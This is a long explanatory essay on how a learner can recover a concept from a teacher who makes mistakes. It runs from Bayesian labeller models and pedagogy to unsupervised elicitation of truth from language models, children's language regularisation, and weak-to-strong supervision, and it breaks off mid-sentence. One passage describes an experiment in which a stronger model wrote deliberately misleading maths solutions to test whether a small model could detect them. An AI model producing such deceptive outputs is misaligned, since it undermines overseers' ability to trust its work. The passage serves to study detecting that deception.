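In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah explained that if someone makes the same mistake every time, a learner that expects only random slips will conclude that the person wanted that result, because the alternative is like a coin landing the wrong way every time. For the same reason, a hypothesis that combines the intended concept with random noise does worse than one that models the labeller. Shah nevertheless said that he had come to mostly agree with a simple model of people, as long as it gives every action a reasonable probability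 and better actions a higher one.

Later research has mostly clarified the problem rather than solved it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much about a goal remains uncertain under each of the most common models of behaviour. They also provide tools for measuring how wrong such a model can be before the conclusions drawn from it become unsound. They consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

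A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the goal, so their behaviour doesn't show where the larger reward is. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which shows its location. Alice's confusion is informative in the same way, because a pupil who knew that she mistook the huskies for wolves would learn from her 50 mistakes that wolves are not dogs.

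### Teachers who choose their examples

We have so far assumed nothing about how Alice's pictures were chosen, but a teacher usually chooses examples to make a point. *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper on teaching by demonstration, compares teaching "even number" with the examples 2, 2, 2 and with the examples 2, 18, 202. All of these numbers are even, but a pupil who saw only the first set would probably think the term meant "the number 2".

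Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turn this into a theory of learning. The teacher prefers examples d that would lead the learner to the right concept h, and the learner knows this:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h).

The sign ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and α measures how hard the teacher tries. If α is 0, she picks at random among the examples that fit. Each equation depends on the other, so one can solve them by starting with a teacher who picks at random and applying them in turn until the answers stop changing.

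Suppose a pupil thinks that a word means "husky", "dog" or "animal", each with probability one third. The teacher shows one picture, of a husky, a poodle or a cat, and labels it 1, meaning that the word applies. If she picked at random from the three, a poodle would rule out "husky" and leave "dog" and "animal" at 50 per cent each.

Now suppose she picks to teach, with α = 1. A teacher of "dog" can show a husky, which would lead the pupil to "dog" with probability 1/3, or a poodle, which would do so with probability 1/2. She therefore shows the poodle 60 per cent of the time. A teacher of "animal" could also show the cat, which would settle the matter, so she shows the poodle only 27 per cent of the time. On seeing a poodle, the pupil now gives "dog" a probability of

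0.60 / (0.60 + 0.27) = 0.69.

If both sides repeat this reasoning, the figure keeps rising towards 1. A teacher of "animal" would have shown a cat, so the choice of picture separated "dog" from "animal", which the label alone did not do.

Shafto and colleagues found that people teach and learn roughly in this way. In one experiment, students marked two points to convey a rectangle's position, and the computer labelled each as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the points inside were in the corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were close to the edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles that put pairs of inside points near the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not. In another experiment, people generalised less broadly from three examples when they heard a teacher had chosen them than when they heard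 the examples were random.

### When the helpful teacher is confused

This theory assumes that the teacher knows the concept and can recognise its examples. Suppose the pupil thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that Alice means "dog" and a 1 per cent chance that she means "dog, unless it is a husky in snow". The pupil also expects her to press the wrong key 5 per cent of the time. Alice picks the only picture of a husky in snow from a set of 25 and labels it 0.

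If the pupil thinks the teacher picked at random, the label is 19 times as likely under the exception as under "dog", so the probability of the exception rises from 1 to 16 per cent.

If the pupil thinks the teacher picked the picture to teach, it becomes stronger evidence for the exception. A teacher of the exception would choose this picture about 81 per cent of the time, because any other would leave the pupil believing "dog". A teacher of "dog" would choose it only about 4 per cent of the time, because the pupil already expects "dog" and no picture makes much difference. The teacher's choice therefore favours the exception by another factor of 20, which raises the probability of the exception to 79 per cent.

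If Alice was careless, the pupil can recover by asking her to label the same picture again. She will probably write 1, which brings the probability of the exception back down to 17 per cent. But if she believes the husky is a wolf, she will write 0 again, and the probability will rise to 99 per cent.

Trying to be helpful can also lead a confused teacher to make more mistakes. The best negative examples lie just outside the concept, and a wolf is just outside "dog". Alice may therefore look for pictures of wolves and pick a husky in snow by mistake, far more often than if she chose pictures at random. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) points out that wrong labels may especially harm learners that expect a helpful teacher, and reports that people without expert training made a few such errors.

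The obvious remedy is for the pupil to consider what the teacher knows. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models a learner who judges whether an informant is knowledgeable and means to help, while also learning words from her. The model reproduced the choices of four-year-olds in four earlier experiments. In one, the children preferred to ask whichever informant had named familiar objects more accurately, and in another they distrusted a puppet described as a "big liar". Eaves later fitted the model to a wider range of ages and found that children's reasoning about intentions developed clearly with age, while their reasoning about knowledge hardly changed.

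In this model, however, an informant who lacks knowledge believes a randomly chosen label, and one who has knowledge is always right. Suppose Alice correctly labels ten animals that the pupil already knows. Random guesses between two labels would all be right only 1 time in 1,024, so the pupil concludes that she is knowledgeable and trusts her label for the husky almost completely. The model doesn't allow for someone who knows a great deal about dogs but has one fixed misconception.

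A designer can add such misconceptions to the model, but to interpret Alice's choice of picture, the pupil also has to know what she thought she was showing. Suppose the pupil again allows a 20 per cent chance that Alice mistakes huskies in snow for wolves. If the pupil expects a confused Alice to choose the picture as readily as a teacher who meant to show the exception, the probability of "dog" returns to 95 per cent. If the pupil expects her to choose it no more often than any other picture, the probability is only 54 per cent.

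People take account of what a teacher knew. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed about a thousand adults cartoons of someone demonstrating a device with four buttons. The adults gave higher ratings to a teacher who knew only two functions and demonstrated both than to one who knew all four and demonstrated only two. The teachers left things out but said nothing false, so the experiment does not show whether people can recognise a misconception.

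Confidence is another clue. *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026) reports that four-year-olds consider only how often informants have been right, while adults also consider whether the informants' confidence matched their accuracy. Alice is as sure about her "wolves" as about her poodles. To discover that her confidence about the "wolves" is misplaced, a pupil would need a way to identify the animals without asking her.

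## Learning a notion through its role in reasoning

A pupil who knows a few facts about animals can check some of Alice's labels without asking her. If she labeled a husky "dog" indoors and "not a dog" an hour later in the snow, one of the labels is wrong, because animals don't change species.

Kaarel's notes suggest that people learn such facts along with the word. On this view, a pupil who learns "dog" acquires a new question, "Is this a dog?", and rules that connect its answer to the answers to other questions. The pupil also learns quick ways to recognise dogs by sight, but these are only aids, and the pupil can overrule them when they conflict with the rules.

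The rules can expose a teacher's mistakes because they may be true of dogs but false of the things Alice would call dogs. Kaarel gives the example of concrete things, such as chairs, and abstract things, such as numbers. Nothing is both, and perhaps everything is one or the other, although philosophers dispute this. Alice's opinions may not follow this rule. She might call a novel concrete on Monday, thinking of the copy on her shelf, and abstract on Tuesday, thinking of the story. A pupil who knows the rule can tell that something has gone wrong, though the problem may be that the word "novel" covers both the copy and the story. Kaarel also gives a looser rule, that studying examples usually helps people understand abstract things. If Alice calls a topic concrete but her pupils understand it only after many examples, they have some reason to doubt her.

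In another example, a teacher shows a child a rabbit and says "one", then shows two chickens and says "two". The child could conclude that "one" means rabbit and "two" means chicken. This fits the demonstration but not the rule 1 + 1 = 2, because a rabbit and another rabbit do not make a chicken. Kaarel adds that this holds for any reasonable meaning of "plus". The condition is needed because a child who could choose any meaning for "plus" could invent an operation that turns two rabbits into a chicken, much as Kripke's sceptic reinterprets "count". The child also needs the demonstration, since the rule would still be true if "one" meant five things and "two" meant ten.

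### Two rules and three pictures

Suppose three of Alice's pictures show a husky called Luna indoors, Luna in snow, and Luna's puppy indoors. Alice labels them 1, 0 and 1. The pupil knows two rules:

- an animal is the same kind of animal in every picture,
- a puppy is the same kind of animal as its mother.

Suppose each label independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the pupil starts by giving equal weight to every set of answers that the rules allow.

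| Rules the pupil uses | Possible sets of answers | Chance that the animal in the snow is a dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5% |
| Same animal, same kind | 4 | 50% |
| Both rules | 2 | 95% |

With only the rule about the same animal, the pupil knows that Alice has made a mistake but can't tell whether it is in the indoor label or the snowy one. The rule about puppies makes Luna's indoor label more likely to be right, because the puppy's label now supports it. Each rule halves the number of possible answers, which is one bit of information. Each also multiplies the odds that the animal in the snow is a dog by 19, which is about 4.2 bits of evidence. That evidence comes from Alice's labels for the other pictures, which had no bearing on the snowy picture until the rules connected them.

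The effect grows with the number of pictures. If Alice's 1,000 pictures show 200 animals five times each, the rule about the same animal reduces the possible sets of answers from 2^1000 to 2^200, which gains 800 bits. If the animals belong to 50 families, the rule about puppies adds another 150 bits. The last 50 bits have to come from labels, because both rules would hold if every animal were a dog or if none were.

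A learner that only predicts Alice's labels would reject the rule about the same animal, because her labels for Luna change with the weather. A learner that also represents what the pictures show can use the rule to compare two hypotheses that no label can distinguish: that Alice means "dog" and makes mistakes, and that she means "dog, unless it is a husky in snow" and makes none. The second hypothesis breaks the rule. If the two are otherwise equally probable, and the learner is 99 per cent sure that Alice's word obeys the rule, the rule contributes log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, in favour of "dog".

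Assuming that mistakes are independent can make the learner confident in a wrong answer. Suppose Alice labels the two indoor pictures and ten pictures of Luna in snow, and labels all ten snow pictures 0. The same calculation then gives odds of 17 billion to one that Luna is not a dog and that both indoor labels are wrong. To avoid this, the learner has to allow for a single confusion that caused all ten mistakes. The rules therefore work best together with a model of how the teacher makes mistakes.

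### Defining a word by a theory

Philosophers call this way of giving a word its meaning *implicit definition*. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1929 how to write it down. Let T(dog) be everything a theory claims about dogs, stated otherwise in words that people already understand. Ramsey replaced the new word with a variable, which gives the claim that something fits the theory:

there is an x such that T(x).

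Rudolf Carnap, a German-American philosopher, added a sentence that only fixes the meaning of the word: if anything fits the theory, dogs do. David Lewis went further in "How to Define Theoretical Terms" (1970) and defined the new word as a name for the one thing that fits. He also allowed the word to name something that fits closely enough. Alice's labels can then be part of the theory, and "dog" can still mean dog even though 50 of the labels are false.

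A theory may fit several notions. The rules about Luna and her puppy are as true of "mammal" as of "dog". The mathematician Max Newman raised an extreme form of this problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. If a theory specifies only how unknown things relate to one another, any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit it. The rules about Luna narrow down "dog" only because the pupil already understands "same animal" and "mother". A learner that had to work out those words from the same theory would get much less help.

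A theory may also describe something that does not exist. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and observers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The name "Vulcan" had as clear a role in his reasoning as "Neptune" did, but there was no such planet. Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the irregularity in 1915.

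### Truth and integrals

Kaarel offers two examples from mathematics in which people reason well with a notion they cannot define. One is truth. Exactly one of a mathematical statement and its negation is true, but it is not always the case that exactly one is provable. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, if a set of axioms is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, and a computer can list the axioms, then there is some statement they neither prove nor disprove. A teacher who confused truth with provability would say that neither this statement nor its negation was true, and a pupil who knew that one of them must be true would notice the mistake.

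Kaarel also claims that an acceptable notion of truth is precisely one that gives every statement a verdict and never conflicts with what one can prove. Gödel's completeness theorem supports this for standard (first-order) logic, because it implies that for any such set of verdicts, there is a mathematical structure in which exactly the statements marked true are true. But many sets of verdicts qualify, including some that mark all the usual axioms of arithmetic as true along with a statement that those axioms are inconsistent. So these requirements don't pick out the truth about the ordinary whole numbers. Kaarel is right that people manage without a definition of truth, but a definition is possible. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that although the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements, a richer language can.

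The other example is the integral, which measures the area under a curve. Kaarel says mathematicians used integrals for about two centuries before they could define them properly. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the 1660s and 1670s, and Bernhard Riemann gave his general definition in 1854, so the figure is about right. The gap is closer to 150 years if one counts Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1823 definition for continuous curves.

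Kaarel's explanation is that mathematicians assumed an object with certain properties, and exactly one object turned out to have them. For continuous curves, two properties are enough:

- the area over an interval is the sum of the areas over its parts,
- the area over an interval lies between its width times the curve's lowest height there and its width times the greatest height.

For the line y = x between 0 and 1, applying the rule about heights to the whole interval shows only that the area is between 0 and 1. With the interval cut into 100 equal strips, the two rules together put the area between 0.495 and 0.505, and as the strips get finer, the only possible value left is 1/2. The same procedure gives a single number for every continuous curve. It fails for some stranger functions. For example, if a function is 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else, any area from 0 to 1 is consistent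 with the rules. Henri Lebesgue's theory of 1902 makes the area 0 by adding a rule about infinitely many pieces.

Students can also use the rules to correct a teacher's recipe. They learn to find an area by reversing differentiation and subtracting the value at one end from the value at the other. For the curve y = 1/x² between −1 and 1, this recipe gives −2. But the curve is never lower than 1 on this interval, which is 2 units wide, so the area must be at least 2. A student can discover that the recipe fails by applying this rule about areas, without a definition of the integral. It fails because the curve goes to infinity at 0.

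Kaarel leaves open how mathematicians knew which properties mattered. Part of the answer may be that they already knew the areas of many shapes and could test a proposed rule against them.

### Consistency in place of labels

AI researchers have tried to use such rules to get true answers out of language models. These models learn to predict text that includes people's misconceptions, so a model may repeat a misconception even if it has also learned the correct answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for the correct answer inside the model without any labels.

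1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Give both texts to the model and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Subtract the average for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves make less difference.
3. Train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true.

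If p is the probability for the "Yes" text and q the probability for the "No" text, the training minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term enforces the rule that a statement and its negation have probabilities that sum to one. Without the other term, the probe could satisfy that rule by answering one half to everything.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to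 83.8 per cent. The rules don't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", since swapping them leaves the score unchanged, so the researchers used whichever reading was more accurate in the evaluation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the rules are far too weak to identify truth. Any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, gives a probe with a perfect score. The probe outputs p = 1 and q = 0 when the question has the property, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it does not, so p + q = 1 and the smaller of the two is 0. Whether Alice would say yes to the question is another such property. The proof shows only that these probes exist. Which one the training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

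Their experiments showed that training does find the wrong ones. One task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy fell to chance, and many probes sorted the texts by the added word. When the text included a character's opinion, the probes predicted that opinion instead of the tone of the review.

A third experiment closely resembles the problem of the husky in snow. The model had to identify the topic of a text. It first saw examples in which the character answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave her wrong answer, though these probes did well on other topics. Two simpler methods, which group the activations without using the rules, mostly gave the right answer.

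Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more rules will not solve the problem, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text, and each person's beliefs are also roughly consistent. They acknowledge that their probes may not have tracked the character's opinion itself. In the film experiment, for example, a probe could have succeeded by detecting which of the words "positive" and "negative" appeared twice.

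### Answers that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation*, a method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed, asks more of a set of answers than freedom from contradiction. Each answer should also be predictable from all the others. The score of a set of answers is

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each answer, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

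where a language model supplies the probabilities and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts from a few random answers, typically eight. It then picks a question, gives it the answer that the model finds most probable in light of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if the score falls, though less and less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting answers.

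| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling truths from common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks and one person's judgements for the third. The correct answers for the third task were themselves decided by a majority vote of four people, so the score cannot reveal an error that most people share. A further task was to tell whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, which people judge poorly. People were right about 60 per cent of the time, while the method was right 79.7 per cent of the time, nearly as often as a model trained on the true answers.

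Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy on the misconceptions only moderately. On the comparison of replies the rules were essential, because without them the search almost always gave every item the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method's success comes mostly from mutual predictability. They also built a task the method was bound to fail, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. It can therefore find a notion that the model already has, such as "dog", but not a private one that Alice has in mind.

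Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain the success of such methods in terms of description length. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability that a language model gives to the whole set. The negative of this value is the number of bits needed to describe the set, as in Solomonoff induction, but with the language model's probabilities in place of the universal prior. In their example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5 per cent choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries. Mayonnaise on both is more coherent, at 1.74 bits against 2.51, even though ketchup is more popular for fries. Internal coherence maximisation uses a close variant of this score.

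They prove that the prior closest to the source of the correct answers has the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They caution that this guarantee is only a lower bound and that they have not compared their method with rival ones. Accuracy in the theorem also means agreement with the source, so if Alice supplied the answers, agreeing with her about huskies in snow would count as accurate.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports the idea that looking at answers together can reveal more than looking at each one separately. A much stronger model wrote solutions to maths problems, some of them deliberately misleading, and a very small language model judged how probable they were. The small model found the misleading solutions more probable when it judged each one alone. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probability more than misleading ones did. Qiu and colleagues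 suggest that a misleading solution has to avoid true statements that would give it away. They do not know whether the result would hold when a model deceives without being told to.

The good results may also depend on convenient test questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of harder test sets. In the first, another feature was more prominent than the truth. In the second, nearly all the examples had the same answer. For example, 99 per cent of the computer commands in one set were safe. The third mixed maths questions with political value judgements. The political judgements have no agreed answer, so a good method should report low confidence on them.

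No method that Canavan and colleagues tested was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only in part. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. In place of internal coherence maximisation, they tested a related method that needs less computation and feeds a model's answers back to it as examples over several rounds. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy, so internal coherence maximisation probably has the same weakness.

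### Consistent mistakes

Alice's confusion about huskies in snow is easy to expose because it conflicts with her other labels. Suppose instead that she mistakes every husky for a wolf. She then labels both Luna and the puppy 0 in every picture. Both rules hold, so the pupil has no reason to suspect a mistake. A litter with a husky mother and a poodle father might raise a doubt if the pupil believes that both parents must be the same kind of animal. But Alice could correctly reply that wolves and dogs sometimes have puppies together.

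Qiu and colleagues consider the worry that their method would settle on a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the language model has learned from so much text that a false system of beliefs usually conflicts with some of it, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out one system. The reply is convincing for Alice's private confusion, because many texts describe huskies as dogs, but weaker for a misconception that most writers share, because the text would then support the mistake.

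The rules also come from fallible people. The rule that a puppy is the same kind of animal as its mother cannot be strictly true, because dogs descend from wolves. Someone who applied it to every generation since those wolves would conclude that every dog is a wolf. If a learner gives the rule a 99.9 per cent chance of holding at each birth, it can safely apply the rule to Luna's puppy, but the chance that the rule holds through 5,000 generations in a row is less than 1 per cent. A learner that treats the rule as evidence of limited strength can therefore use it to correct Alice's label without concluding that every dog is a wolf.

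Experts make mistakes about rules too. The German logician Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on a principle which implied that, for any condition, there is a set of the things that meet it. In 1902 Russell pointed out that there cannot be a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, because it would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Mathematicians replaced the principle but kept most of what they believed about sets, including that sets exist. A learner could have made this correction only if it was willing to revise rules and relied on them as well as on examples, since the contradiction came from a rule.

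Rules help most against a consistent mistake when they lead to something people can check without relying on the teacher, such as a genetic test of Luna. But the pupil would still need the rule that ancestry determines what kind of animal Luna is, and would probably have learned that rule from another teacher.

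## Learners who do better than their teachers

Some real learners make fewer mistakes than the people who taught them. One was a deaf boy whom researchers call Simon. He learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his parents, who were also deaf but had both learned it after the age of 15. Like most people who learn a language late, they often left out a required part of a sign or used the wrong part, and nothing in the context predicted when. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, tested Simon when he was seven. He signed far more regularly than his parents, and on most parts of signs he did as well as eight children whose parents were native signers.

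Simon is like the pupil who learns "dog" from Alice without learning her mistakes. But he may have only repeated whatever his parents signed most often, without working out what they should have signed.

### Simon and his parents

The test covered signs for moving objects, which have separate parts for the movement, the location and the objects involved. A handshape stands for each object. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, a mathematical study of the same case, give these figures for how often each person used a form:

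| Form | Parents | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct movements and locations | 65–75% | about 20 points higher |
| Correct handshapes for the second object in a scene | 43% and 37% | 59% |
| Correct handshape for a plane | 44% and 11% | 67% |
| Incorrect handshape for a vehicle | 67% and 47% | 73% |

For vehicles, Simon's parents favoured a handshape that is wrong in ASL, and he used it more often than either of them did. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) point out in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* that he was therefore unlikely to be learning from another signer, who would have shown him the right one. He seems to have used his parents' most common forms more consistently than they did, which usually made his signing more correct because those forms were usually right.

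Hudson Kam and Newport describe three deaf children who learned ASL from hearing parents and made it more regular. They also describe immigrants' children in Stockholm who learned Swedish mainly from adults who had learned it late. These children spoke more consistently than the adults, but their Swedish still differed from that of ethnic Swedes.

### Strengthening the commonest form

Mandelshtam and Komarova show that a very simple learner can outdo its teacher in this way. Suppose a sign has two forms, A and B. The learner keeps a score between 0 and L and uses form A with probability score/L. Each A from the teacher raises the score by one and each B lowers it by one, unless the score is already at the end of the scale. If the teacher uses A a share q of the time, and r = q/(1 − q), the learner's long-run share of A is

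1 + (1/L) × [ (L + 1)/(r^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(r − 1) ].

When L is above 1 and q is above one half, this is higher than q and approaches 1 as L grows. The more frequent form keeps pushing the score towards its own end of the scale, so the score spends most of its time there. However, a larger L makes the learner slower.

With L = 9, a learner whose teacher uses a form 57 per cent of the time comes to use it 73 per cent of the time. These figures match, respectively, the parents' average and Simon's figure for the wrong vehicle handshape. A form that the teacher uses 70 per cent of the time rises to 92 per cent in the learner, close to Simon's results for movements and locations. Two figures are a weak test, and Mandelshtam and Komarova caution that the scores for movements and locations are averages over several parts of signs.

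The formula covers only two forms and can't explain the result for the plane, for which the parents used the right handshape 28 per cent of the time on average. But if they spread their mistakes over several wrong handshapes, the right one may still have been the most common. In computer simulations with three forms, the learner strengthened the most common form even when the teacher used it less than half the time.

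This learner starts with no knowledge of grammar and has no notion of a mistake. If a teacher used a wrong form every time, the learner would learn to use it every time too. Alice always gives a husky in snow the label 0, so the learner would copy her.

### Made-up languages

Simon is a single case, and nobody controlled what his parents signed. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, therefore taught forty adults a made-up language. Over six sessions, the adults watched short films and heard a sentence describing each scene. The language had 51 words and was regular except for its *determiners*, small words like "the" that followed the nouns. One group heard a determiner after every noun, and the others heard one after 45, 60 or 75 per cent of nouns. The researchers deleted the rest at random, so neither the noun nor its place in the sentence predicted whether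 a determiner would follow.

The adults used determiners about as often as they had heard them. In each inconsistent group, at least three-quarters of the adults varied without any clear pattern.

Fifteen children, aged six on average, completed a simpler version with 17 words and one determiner.

| What the children heard in sentences | Always used it | Never used it | Followed another pattern | Varied |
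|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner with every noun | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Determiner with 60% of nouns | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Five of the seven children with inconsistent input spoke consistently, but four of them did so by dropping the determiner. One reason may be that the researchers first taught the nouns without a determiner. If those drills count, only 35 per cent of the nouns had one, so leaving it out was the most common form. Even among the children who heard perfectly regular sentences, two never used the determiner, and a third used it only in sentences with both a subject and an object.

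The children were therefore imposing regularity, and they did not always choose the pattern that the sentences favoured. They also had no hidden rule to recover, because the sentences were made by deleting determiners at random, not by a speaker who meant to use one every time and sometimes forgot.

In 2009, Hudson Kam and Newport varied the kind of inconsistency learners heard. Sixty adults heard the main determiner with 60 per cent of nouns. With the other 40 per cent, one group heard no determiner, and the other four groups heard 2, 4, 8 or 16 different determiners at random. The group that heard no determiner again matched their input. The more alternatives adults heard, the more often they used the main determiner, and with 16 alternatives they used it almost 90 per cent of the time.

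A further experiment kept the 16 rare determiners just as rare but always paired each one with its own noun. Adults then learned them all. They had dropped the rare forms earlier because those forms were unpredictable, not because they were rare.

Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, found a similar difference in young children, who learned variation that followed a rule but regularised variation that did not. Older children behaved more like adults. In some experiments, however, children have regularised variation that followed a rule, and in others they have learned variation that did not.

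This is discouraging for Alice's pupil. Alice's mistake about huskies depends on the breed and the weather, so it resembles a rare determiner that always goes with the same noun. A learner who removes only unpredictable variation would keep the mistake.

Researchers also disagree about whether children regularise what they learn or only what they say. *When regularization gets it wrong* argues that children oversimplify only when they speak, perhaps because rarer forms are harder to recall in time. Some of the 2005 results suggest that children also regularise what they learn. Children who had heard determiners used inconsistently rated sentences with a missing determiner no higher than sentences with a misplaced one, although they had heard determiners omitted but never misplaced.

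In *Statistical language learning*, Newport holds that a theory of language learning must account for the changes learners make and for the differences between children and adults. One proposal is that children regularise because they can keep track of less. Their success would then be a by-product of a limitation, and Solomonoff induction, which can keep track of everything, would be the learner least likely to share that success. Another proposal, which Perkins and Hunter modelled, is that children expect errors from the start. Simon's results are consistent with either proposal.

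### Choosing the likeliest answer

Psychologists had already seen similar behaviour in experiments without language. Suppose one of two lights flashes at each turn, the left one 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, with no pattern. Most adults guess "left" about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right on

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent

of turns. Always guessing "left" would be right on 70 per cent. Young children are more likely than adults to favour the commoner light, and some choose it every time.

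Both strategies can rest on the same forecast. Language models make the choice between them explicit with a setting called *temperature*, written τ (tau). If a model gives option i the probability p_i, it chooses that option with a probability proportional to

p_i^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its predicted probabilities without changing them, like the learner in Chater and Vitányi's theorem. As the temperature approaches 0, it comes closer to always choosing the most likely option.

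The adults in the 2009 experiment behaved roughly like a model at a temperature of two-thirds. At that temperature, a form with a 60 per cent share rises to only 65 per cent if a single alternative has the other 40 per cent, but to 88 per cent if 16 alternatives have 2.5 per cent each.

*Transcendence* (2024) applied the idea to chess. The researchers trained language models only to predict the next move in games by players rated below a set limit. At a low temperature, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest this was because the games were less varied.

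Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move, and 5 per cent choose each of 12 worse moves. A model that copies the players exactly will find the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always chooses the most likely move will find it every time. No single player has to be that good, because different players make different mistakes, so no wrong move is as common as the best one.

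But if 60 per cent of the players fall into the same trap, the low-temperature model will fall into it every time. It would have done better by copying the players exactly, because it would then have fallen into the trap only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature strengthens whatever is most common, as Simon did with the vehicle handshape.

The researchers describe their result as the removal of errors and say they have no evidence that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. They also tested the idea on question answering and on simple artificial models, but their main evidence comes from chess. Chess is a favourable case because different weak players often make different blunders.

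### When people share the mistake

Many popular beliefs are false, and people who hold them tend to express them in similar words. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best language model tested answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Many of the models' false answers were popular misconceptions.

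The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually did better on other tasks. Lin and colleagues expected this if models learn false answers from their training text, because a model that imitates the text better also imitates its falsehoods better. Lowering the temperature cannot help when the misconception is the most likely continuation.

These models dated from 2021 or earlier and had learned almost entirely by predicting text. Lin and colleagues suggested that training on another objective would improve truthfulness more than just making models larger, and this has largely proved right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback, and much better afterwards. Internal coherence maximisation also did well at distinguishing these truths from the misconceptions, though that is easier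 than writing a truthful answer. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

A model can evidently learn both a misconception and the correct answer from the same body of text. Some of its writers repeat the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and others explain that this is a superstition. Further training can then make the model give the correct answer. Alice's 1,000 labels contain no such second source, so a pupil who has only those labels has not learned a correct answer that further training could elicit.

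### A strong pupil and a weak teacher

Modern language models do bring other knowledge to a task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI asked how much this helps a capable model learn from a less capable one. The setup stood in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

1. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task.
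2. The small model, as the teacher, labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to measure how well it could have done.

They then calculated the share of the gap that the student had recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy of the large model − teacher's accuracy).

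If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the copy trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy.

The student usually beat its teacher. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Students recovered little of the gap on chess puzzles when the teacher was much weaker, and only about a tenth of it when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

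The researchers' explanation is that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its earlier training on text, so the weak labels mainly show it which part of that knowledge the task requires. Similarly, a pupil who already knows what huskies are needs Alice's labels only to find out that she is talking about dogs.

**The confidence term.** The researchers improved the student by rewarding it for trusting its own judgement. The student minimised

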